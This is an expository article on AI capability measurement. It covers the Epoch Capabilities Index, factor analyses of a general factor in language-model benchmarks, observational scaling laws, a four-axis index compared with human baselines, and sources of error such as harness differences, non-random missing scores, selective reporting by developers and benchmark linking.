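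Anthropic also uses this method. Its system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety and capability tests, has a section on the model's ECI trajectory. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that section, describes an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few scores connect these benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's numbers are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

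Anthropic looked for an acceleration by dividing the slope of the recent trend by the slope of the earlier one. The ratio varied widely, from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the trend was split, and Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by human researchers, according to *Overview*, a summary of the whole card. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that the same scores mark the start of a faster trend. The ratio doesn't identify the cause of the acceleration, so Anthropic's explanation has to rest on other evidence.

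### Are equal steps really equal?

All these statements about pace assume that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In August 2026, Lewis objected in *General capability* that this equality comes from the assumed curve, not from the data.

Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 corresponds to a capability gain of 0.41 units, while a rise from 85% to 95% corresponds to 1.21 units, three times as much. If scores instead rose linearly with capability between 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues found that a linear model of this kind fitted their data as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864, so we cannot tell from their data which rises in score reflect equal gains in capability.

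One can even change the scale without changing a single prediction. Let c = e^C and d = e^D. The formula then becomes

expected score = c^α/(c^α + d^α),

which gives exactly the same expected scores. With a slope of 1, it is the Bradley–Terry formula with the benchmark as the opponent. If C rises by 0.55 each year, c grows by 73% each year. Steady progress on one scale is thus exponential growth on the other, and no benchmark result could favour either description.

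Lewis accepts that most other choices of curve would preserve the order of the models and the general upward trend. The more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. There is little reason why progress in chess puzzles, science questions and programming should all follow one shape. Without this assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

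This matters because people design benchmarks for the models of their time. Suppose progress is constant, but tests written after 2024 have a different shape from older ones. The fit would then give wrong estimates of the distances they cover, and the trend could bend in 2024 anyway. Lewis suggests that such an artefact could also have affected METR's time horizons, so the two measures may not independently confirm that progress accelerated.

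Epoch AI holds that a change in the index's slope over time indicates faster or slower progress, which requires each point to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. It doesn't claim that usefulness, economic value or anything else people care about rises in proportion to the index. When the index appeared, for instance, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

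Lewis shows only that a hidden distortion is possible. For it to explain the whole rise from 6 to 14 points a year, the index would have to overstate distances on newer benchmarks by a factor of more than two. One test would be to refit the index with several curve shapes, or only with benchmarks that existed before the first reasoning models. If the acceleration disappeared, it would look like a product of the method. A distortion common to all the curves would still be conceivable if the acceleration remained, but it would be harder to defend.

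For many purposes, readers can translate a gap on the index back into expected benchmark scores, using the fitted curve that Epoch AI publishes for every benchmark. Going from 145 to 150 raises the expected score from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. These changes don't depend on how the scale is stretched between those two points.

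## Factor analyses: one ability or several

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number because its formula assumes that a single capability underlies performance on every benchmark. Psychologists have argued over the same assumption about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones. He proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern and developed factor analysis to measure it. Since 2023, researchers have applied the method to AI, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

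### Loadings and shared variance

Factor analysis works with the correlations between benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, both may depend on the same factor. With one factor and standardised scores, the method assumes that

score = loading × factor + specific part.

Each model has one value of the factor, and each benchmark has one loading, which is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the benchmark's variance across models that the factor explains. The specific part covers whatever affects only a single benchmark, including measurement error. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

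Suppose three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on a single factor. Their pairwise correlations are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The squared loadings average 0.60, so the factor explains 60% of the variance.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not separate out a specific part. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including noise. For the same three benchmarks and the same models, the first principal component explains 72% of the variance, so percentages from the two methods are not comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, gives a practical reason to prefer factor analysis. If a benchmark's answer format causes some models to make errors, factor analysis can assign those errors to the specific part, while PCA mixes them into the estimates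 of ability.

### Choosing the number of factors

PCA splits a table with n benchmarks into as many as n components. The eigenvalue of a component is the variance it explains, in units of one benchmark's variance, so the eigenvalues add up to n. In the example they are 2.17, 0.56 and 0.28. Researchers use several rules to decide how many factors to keep:

- Kaiser's rule keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, which explain more than a single benchmark's worth of variance.
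- Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same size and keeps the components whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones.
- A variance threshold keeps adding components until together they explain, say, 85%.
- Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. One of them, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

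These rules can give different results. In the example, Kaiser's rule keeps one component, but an 85% threshold keeps two, even though a single factor produced all the correlations.

When there are several factors, rotating them changes every loading but not the fit, so the loadings are as arbitrary as the coordinates of EmbedLLM's vectors. Suppose a study includes two coding tests and two mathematics tests. The table gives two descriptions of the same results.

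| | Description 1: general factor | Description 1: coding versus mathematics | Description 2: coding factor | Description 2: mathematics factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coding test | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Each mathematics test | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Share of explained variance | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Both descriptions imply a correlation of 0.80 between tests of the same subject and 0.48 between tests of different subjects. One researcher could report a dominant general ability and another could report two equally important abilities, and no one could tell from any benchmark scores which researcher was right.

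### What the studies found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They analysed the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors overlapped. According to Kearns, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The sample was very small for this kind of analysis, and the comparative fit index was only 0.70.

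In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 22 tests. One factor explained 85% of the variance, and a second raised this only to 87%. A separate analysis of 88 models on ten language tasks also gave 85%. But 19 of the 22 tests in the main analysis were MMLU subjects with the same format and kind of question, so high correlations were to be expected. Later papers quote either 85% or 65.6% as the study's result, because it exists in two versions with different data.

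The final version, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), used 591 models and 12 tests and is the source of the 65.6% figure. In people, a general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance in intelligence tests. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities below it, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that structure gave impossible results. A single factor did not fit well either. They settled on a general factor for all 12 tests and a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

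The 65.6% figure is the better one to quote because it comes from the published version, which used a more carefully chosen set of models and tests. But the questions in nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, and none of the tests measured spatial ability, so Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence.

#### Newer models and benchmarks

A more recent analysis gave a similar result with harder and more varied tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, including tests of coding, mathematics, science and tool use. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

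These loadings show how well a single number can predict a score. If a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is also the typical error of guessing the average for every model. For someone who knew the general factor exactly, the error would shrink to

20 × √(1 − loading²),

or about 7 points for GPQA Diamond and 13 for Humanity's Last Exam. As with BenchPress's predictions, that is accurate enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to order close rivals.

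Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, drawn from a set of 17, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference supports a general factor, because if mathematics and coding were separate abilities, correlations would be clearly higher within each field than between them. However, some pairs had as few as five models tested on both benchmarks, so individual correlations are unreliable.

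#### Evidence for more factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They used language models to help name the factors, which include comprehension of long documents, social and ethical judgment, and precision. Tasks with the same format often loaded on different factors. For example, GPQA loaded on graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA loaded on comprehension of long documents. Two models with nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different profiles across the factors.

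The number of skills, eight, depends heavily on the method. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a threshold of 85% of the variance, and they call eight a compromise between statistical support and interpretability. Their sample was also small, with 1.4 models per test. Ilić cites a recommendation of at least five test-takers per test. The study shows that finer differences between models exist, but the boundaries between the eight skills could easily shift with other models or tasks.

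Models from the same developer can also share a pattern of scores. In 2025 Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, described benchmark scores as general capability plus "Claudiness", a second component on which Anthropic's Claude models differed from other models. Ho and colleagues saw a consistent pattern in the errors of Epoch's index, where Claude and Gemini models deviated in opposite directions on the same benchmarks. The two-factor correction in BenchPress also captures patterns of this kind. A provider-specific component could reflect which tasks a company trains its models for rather than an ability.

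A smaller factor matters more when models are specialised. In the coding and mathematics example, a model might have average general ability but be two standard deviations towards coding on the other factor. The general factor alone would predict average scores on every benchmark, while the full formula predicts scores 0.8 standard deviations above average in coding and 0.8 below in mathematics. If a sample contains only general-purpose models, few of them will be that specialised, and the smaller factor will explain little variance. A dominant general factor in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that one number would also describe a model built for a single job.

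### Why a general factor need not be a general ability

A general factor summarises correlations that several causes can produce. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes this statistical pattern from the claim that one capacity inside the test-takers causes it. Psychologists agree that the pattern exists in people but still dispute its cause.

#### Release date

Any two skills that improve over time will correlate for that reason alone, the same problem as in the comparison between Epoch's index and time horizons. If the skills improve steadily and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is

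(variance due to date)/(variance due to date + other variance).

If the models' release dates are spread widely enough to contribute a variance of 4, and the other variance is 1, the correlation is 0.80. If all the models come from a single season and dates contribute only 0.25, the correlation is 0.20. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. For instance, METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

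Krakauer studied how the general factor changed over time, using published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then divided the models into periods and used four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (a coding test) and two mathematics tests.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
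|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which improved more in mathematics than in recalling facts. But Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has only four models, too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also explain the decline. By late 2024, strong models scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, so much of the remaining difference between their scores may have been noise, which is uncorrelated across tests. The analysis of 156 newer models, which used harder benchmarks, still found a single factor.

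#### Model size and training data

Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. In a sample that mixes small and large models, part of the general factor will therefore reflect size.

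General ability can still be real even if the factor mostly reflects model size. Size may be why some models are more capable in general, just as age is one reason older children are more capable than younger ones. The objection is stronger when someone compares models of equal size, because a factor that mostly reflects size captures little of how they differ.

Training data can have a similar effect. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer with more and better text may improve its model in many unrelated subjects at once. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and work on several at the same time. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no equivalent of this feedback between tests and test-takers.

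#### Overlapping skills

Test scores can correlate even if no general ability exists. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent skills. Suppose there are 100 equally important skills, and each test uses a random half of them. Two tests then share 25 skills on average, so their correlation averages 25/50, or 0.5. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor.

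Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For example, a model that gets better at reading might learn more from mathematics textbooks. Benchmark scores alone can't distinguish these explanations from a single underlying ability. Which one is correct makes no difference for predicting scores, but it matters for predicting whether training a model on one kind of task will improve it on all the others.

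#### The choice of benchmarks

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the benchmarks test. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an adapted version of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which one completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on ten standard benchmarks. For the six models with results on ARC-AGI-2, a newer set of visual puzzles, the correlation between the two puzzle tests was 0.87. These results suggest a separate visual ability that the standard benchmarks miss. With ten models, however, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

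The full set of tests, which also covers memory for locations and switching between rules, correlated strongly (0.86) with the benchmark average, so new kinds of tests do not necessarily measure new abilities.

### Separating scale from capability

If model size drives much of the general factor, researchers could include size in the formula and see what remains. Researchers have done this in two lines of work, for different purposes.

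Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws in 2024. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or from the computing power used in training. They work best within one family of models, because different developers get different results from the same computing power. As Kearns explains, Ruan and colleagues put a short list of capabilities between computing power and performance:

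capability = t × log(computing power) + v,

logit(score on a task) = β₁ × capability 1 + β₂ × capability 2 + β₃ × capability 3 + constant.

The values t and v are specific to each model family and reflect how efficiently it turns computing power into capability. The second formula is the same for all families, so a Llama model and a model from another developer can help to fit the same curve, even if one of them needed ten times the computing power to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues later used a relation of the same form between capability and computing power for Epoch's index.

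Ruan and colleagues obtained the capabilities by applying PCA to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained 96.7%. They then fitted the second formula on weaker models and used it to predict how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks, including some on which earlier research had reported sudden jumps in ability at a certain model size. The predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or parameter counts.

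#### Kearns's model

Kearns argues that factor analyses and observational scaling laws both confuse scale with capability. The dominant factor in factor analyses and the first principal component in observational scaling laws may both stand in for model size. Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model that combines the two approaches. In this model, model size affects several capabilities, which determine the scores together with errors specific to each test.

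The data were the results of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles that covers such things as sarcasm, dates and keeping track of objects. Kearns fitted five factors, the number that parallel analysis suggested, with and without model size. Some versions used raw scores. Others used a logit that corrects for guessing:

ln((score − guessing score)/(1 − score)).

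| Scores used | Model size in the formula | Shares of explained variance (largest factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Logits | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Logits | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns compares the first row with the last and concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size and that it disappears once the analysis accounts for size. The middle row does not support this, because the dominant factor had already split up when the scores were converted to logits, and adding model size changed almost nothing. Part of the split could also come from rotation, since the same variance can be divided among five factors in many ways. The method also allows the factors to correlate, so those correlations could still reflect a general ability.

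The same thesis includes a simpler and more informative check on the effect of model size. Kearns predicted each subtask's scores from the number of parameters and correlated the residuals. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3. With 19 subtasks, that is a fall in the first component's share of the variance from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but a large part remains. Some of the remainder may still reflect scale, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text.

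The three main factors are at least easy to interpret. One covers simple counting and parsing, another reasoning and common sense, and the third puzzles with many steps. Scores on each successive factor start to rise at a larger model size, so the factors may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as the kind of thinking required.

To test the predictions of the new model, Kearns left out each subtask in turn and used the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on it to predict the scores of the other 20%. The average squared error, in logit units, was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for the PCA method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for model size alone. Kearns's model did better than PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the gap in average error came from a single subtask. The much larger error for size alone is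 clearer evidence that other test scores contain a lot of information about an AI model that its parameter count does not.

### Four axes and human baselines

A single ability scale fits comparisons between AI models and people less well than comparisons among AI models. In the formula of Epoch's index, every benchmark has a positive slope, so a model or person with higher capability must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. Science and engineering graduates solved 98% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scored 50% on ARC-AGI and 90% on GPQA Diamond would rank below these people on the puzzles but above them on the science questions, and no pair of positions on a single scale can fit both results.

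The four-axis version of Epoch's index, published in September 2026, was built to solve this problem. Each test-taker, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive loadings a₁ to a₄, a difficulty d and a guessing score g:

z = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d,

expected score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−z)).

As an example with two of the axes, suppose a puzzle test depends only on the first ability and a four-option science test depends only on the second, both with loadings of 1 and difficulties of 0. People with abilities of 4 and −4 would score 98% on the puzzles and 26% on the science questions. A model with abilities of 0 and 2 would score 50% and 91%.

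Because the formula adds up the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In an alternative version, a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation for that version did not settle on a solution.

They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
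| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Below people, but no leading model has taken the most typical tests |

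On the hazardous chemistry questions, experts with doctorates in the field scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. Such tests reward knowing facts from the whole subject, which few chemists need to do. The index's developers therefore read the result as evidence of broad recall more than of an ability to do science.

#### How far the data support four axes

The table behind the index has only 6% of its cells filled. An average test-taker has about six scores, and the fit estimates four abilities from them. The human data consist of 52 scores spread over nine groups, from average people to committees of experts.

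The axes depend partly on the makers' assumptions, because there was too little data for the scores alone to determine them. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes. The makers therefore added two assumptions. The first was that experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new model in a product line would improve on its predecessor, though the data could override this. With both assumptions, all runs produced the same four axes. When the fit was limited to three axes, the runs still produced different ones.

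Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one. The data include only 52 human scores, so most of the improvement probably comes from differences between AI models. This improvement is evidence against a purely one-dimensional view of models, but the test somewhat favoured the four-axis formula because the makers treated each effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker. When they left out one score, a nearly identical model's score on the same benchmark often remained. Leaving out whole model families would show how much of the advantage carries over to new models.

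The comparison with people is less certain than the axes. In four of the ten final runs, the human groups had different positions on the axes, and these runs fit the scores as well as the other six. The human groups were on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis, which would mean that models were about to overtake all of them. On fluid intelligence, the same four runs placed the best models below the average person instead of above.

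This uncertainty also affects forecasts. If recent trends continue, models in the six majority runs reach expert level on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and pass the top human performers by mid-2028. The other runs shift such dates by a few months to several years. More human results would narrow the range, especially on long agentic tasks, where only a few measurements exist.

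## Comparability problems shared by all the methods

ONEBench, EmbedLLM, BenchPress and the Epoch index all start from a score matrix, but they handle its gaps and units differently.

| | ONEBench | EmbedLLM | BenchPress | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Results on single items | Right or wrong answers to single questions, plus the questions' text | Published benchmark scores | Benchmark scores from Epoch AI's own tests, leaderboards and developers |
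| Output | One strength per model, and so a ranking | A vector per model and the chance of a right answer | Predictions for the missing scores | One capability per model, with an interval, and a difficulty and slope per benchmark |
| Missing cells | Each item ranks only the models that took it | The original data have none | The method predicts them | The fit uses only known scores, and models with several scores link the benchmarks |
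| Mixed metrics | Every result becomes a ranking | Only right-or-wrong labels | Logits for percentages, then standardised columns | Only scores between 0 and 1, so no Elo ratings |
| A new model requires | Results on items that other models took | Answers to the training questions and retraining | A few known scores, preferably five or more | At least four benchmark scores |

All four methods also treat scores on the same benchmark as comparable. If model A has 70% and model B has 75%, the 5 points count in B's favour, even if B had more time to think or its developer had trained it on similar questions.

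### Harnesses, prompts and reasoning effort

A model's benchmark score depends partly on the evaluation harness, which is the software, prompts and settings used to run the benchmark. The harness determines the wording of the questions, the length of the answers and the rule for extracting a final answer from the model's text. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Every Eval Ever* that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, citing earlier research, note that changing the harness can shift a score by more than 5 points. Even with identical prompts, randomness in a model's answers can change its score by 1 to 3 points between runs.

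Benchmarks for agents, which work through a task in many steps, also need a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results. The Decoder describes tests in which Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different amounts of computing resources. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect of chance alone by collecting 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models with two scaffolds.

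| What varied | Benchmark | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, with Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 |
| Scaffold, with GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 6 |
| Only the run | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 |

Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces the effect of random variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points between runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 16 runs would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. But if all 16 runs use the same scaffold, averaging doesn't remove the scaffold's effect, so the result still isn't comparable with runs that used a different one.

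One could try to correct for the harness by adding a term h to the Epoch formula:

logit(expected score) = α(C − D) + h.

Estimating h requires some models to have results from both harnesses. The correction also assumes that a harness helps every model equally, but it doesn't always. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised one Claude Opus model's accuracy and lowered another's. In such cases, a score describes a combination of model and scaffold. Epoch AI therefore lists Terminal-Bench results by model and agent tool. It adds that some tools adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't correct for.

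Scoring rules can also change the order of models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of vulnerabilities and identify attackers. The benchmarks extracted and scored answers differently, and their rankings of the same ten models had a tau of only 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. With ten models, a tau this low is compatible with no agreement, but close competitors could also have swapped places by chance. A single component still explained 95% of the variance across the study's tasks, so even a very strong general factor does not determine how close competitors rank.

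The most reliable remedy is to run every model with the same harness and enough computing resources. Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0 by running its tasks with generous limits on time, processors and memory, then choosing limits that did not affect the results. This remedy cannot be applied to scores that have already been published. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one setting per model, usually the one its developer features most, and accept the remaining differences because requiring a single controlled set-up would leave too few scores.

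### Gaps that are not random

How much harm an empty cell does depends on why it is empty. If evaluators stop running easy benchmarks on strong models, the Epoch formula can handle the gaps, because a model's other scores already show that it is strong. BenchPress is more vulnerable, since it measures each model against the average of the models tested on the same benchmark. If a cell is empty because someone withheld a bad score, neither method can recover the score, because the known scores don't show that it was withheld.

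The mathematical guarantees for matrix completion usually assume that scores are missing at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that their table violates this assumption, because popular models and benchmarks have far more scores than the rest. The collection by Batzner and colleagues is similarly uneven, with five companies accounting for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. Estimates of a benchmark's properties therefore mostly reflect those companies' models and may fit others less well.

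An evaluator could measure this error by running tests for a random sample of the model-benchmark pairs that have no score and comparing the results with the predictions. Hiding published scores and predicting them cannot reveal the error.

### Selective reporting

Suppose a model takes eight equally hard benchmarks, and its true level on them is 1.0 logits, or 73%. Each result has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, about 6 percentage points. If the developer publishes all eight results, their average is unbiased, with a standard error of 0.11 logits.

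If the developer publishes only the best four of the eight scores, the estimate rises. With normally distributed noise, those four scores are on average 0.43, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.05 logits above the true level. The mean excess is 0.22 logits, which raises the estimate to 1.22 logits, or 77%. The model therefore seems 4 points better than it is, even though every published score is genuine.

Testing on more benchmarks does not help if the developer still publishes only the better half of its scores. With 100 benchmarks, the standard error of the full average falls to 0.03 logits, but the average of the best 50 is 0.24 logits too high. An error of 0.22 logits amounts to about 1 point on the Epoch index for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and almost 3 points for one with WeirdML's.

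If all developers selected equally strongly, a joint fit would underestimate the benchmarks' difficulty, but the gaps between models would hardly change. Comparisons between models become less accurate when some developers select more than others, or when one model's scores come from independent testers and another's from its developer. Using the highest score when a model was tested in several settings, as Ho and colleagues did, has a similar effect. With the noise in the example, the best score from three equally good settings would be 0.25 logits too high on average.

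Nobody knows how large this effect is, partly because unpublished results leave no record. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures, about half and about four in five, for the share of scores that come from a model's own developer, and the two seem to conflict. By either figure, developers supply a large part of the evidence about their own models.

The scores that developers publish are mostly accurate. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. One exception was the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which had a reported score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings. The comparison covers only published scores, so it doesn't measure how selectively developers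 choose which benchmarks to report.

Epoch AI reduces the problem by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. It currently lists 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 in its overview, and runs 13 of the 59 itself. Developers could also commit to a list of benchmarks before testing a model, so that a missing result would be visible.

### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

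In educational testing, putting two tests on one scale is called linking. Testers can link tests through common items, which appear in both tests, or common test-takers, who take both. Common items must be equally difficult in both tests, and common test-takers must have the same ability both times. Testers can also give each test to a separate group chosen at random from the same population, but old and new AI models are not such groups.

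Most pairs of AI benchmarks share no items, so their scores are linked through models tested on both. Unlike students, models with fixed weights don't learn or forget between tests, which makes them better suited to this. But a model run with a different reasoning effort or scaffold counts as a different test-taker.

With slopes of 1, the link is the average difference between the common models' results:

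difficulty of new − difficulty of old = average of (logit on old − logit on new).

If both results have noise of 0.3 logits, the difference between them has noise of √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42 logits. With n common models, the standard error of the link is 0.42/√n. The standard error of a chain of k such links with independent errors is √k times as large.

| Common models per link | Error of one link, in logits | Error of four links in a row |
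|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that pairs of benchmarks often share only 5 to 12 models. Even these may be of little use if they all score near 100% on an older benchmark and near 0% on a newer one. Estimating the slopes as well requires shared models that clearly differ in ability and score in the middle range of both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tried to secure enough overlap by dropping models scored on three or fewer benchmarks, and their results stayed similar when they changed this cutoff.

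Revising a benchmark also creates a need for linking. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, because it dropped eight of the previous 74, and it revised 20 of those it kept, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Even the 46 tasks with unchanged content may have become easier, because the new version also adjusts time and memory limits, so they may not be reliable common items. Running a few models on both versions would measure any change in difficulty. More generally, evaluators could run the same set of weak, medium and strong models on every new benchmark, at least while those models remain available.

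### Near-duplicate benchmarks

Several tests of the same skill give that skill extra weight. Suppose a model is 0.6 logits above its general level in mathematics and 0.3 below it in both coding and science. With one benchmark per field, the deviations cancel out. With three mathematics benchmarks, the average is

(3 × 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24 logits too high.

This error is as large as the one from publishing only the best half of the results, although nobody has withheld anything.

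Duplicates also make an estimate look more certain than it is. If n scores each have noise σ, and the noise of any two has a correlation of ρ, their average has a standard error of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n).

If each benchmark's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.3, an ability estimate based on four benchmarks has a standard error of 0.15 when the errors are independent. When the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.28, hardly better than the 0.30 from a single benchmark. A fit that assumes independent errors would still give 0.15.

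Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged variants of the same model or benchmark because near-copies would have made prediction trivially easy and produced a simple structure unrelated to ability. Merging reduced their collection by 7%, from 4,493 scores to 4,177. The Epoch index still has four entries for FrontierMath, an old and a new version of each of two difficulty levels, although probably few models have scores on all four.

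Correlations alone are a poor way to find duplicates, because even benchmarks from different fields have a median rank correlation of 0.68 in Epoch AI's data. It is better to group benchmarks by shared items, source or skill and divide a fixed weight among the members of each group. Someone still has to decide what counts as a group. For example, two mathematics contests from different years might be grouped by skill, but they share no questions, and including both averages out some noise.

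### Guessing floors and faulty answer keys

Errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If g is the guessing score and m the practical maximum, the usual correction for guessing becomes

corrected score = (score − g)/(m − g).

In the next table, g is 25%, as on a test with four options, and m is either 100% or 95%.

| Score | Logit, uncorrected | Logit, corrected for guessing | Logit, corrected for guessing and a 95% maximum |
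|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −2.64 | −2.56 |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.87 | 2.56 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 2.44 | 4.23 |

Correcting for guessing matters most for weak models, and correcting for the maximum achievable score matters most for strong ones. Going from 90% to 94% is a gain of 0.55 logits without either correction and 1.67 with both. The Epoch index corrects for guessing, while BenchPress uses logits of the raw percentages.

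Evaluators can use the number of answer options to calculate the score expected from guessing, but they usually don't know the maximum achievable score because the answer key may contain errors. They can estimate the maximum by having experts check a sample of the key. Inferring it from the best models' scores is riskier, because a weakness shared by those models would look like an error in the key.

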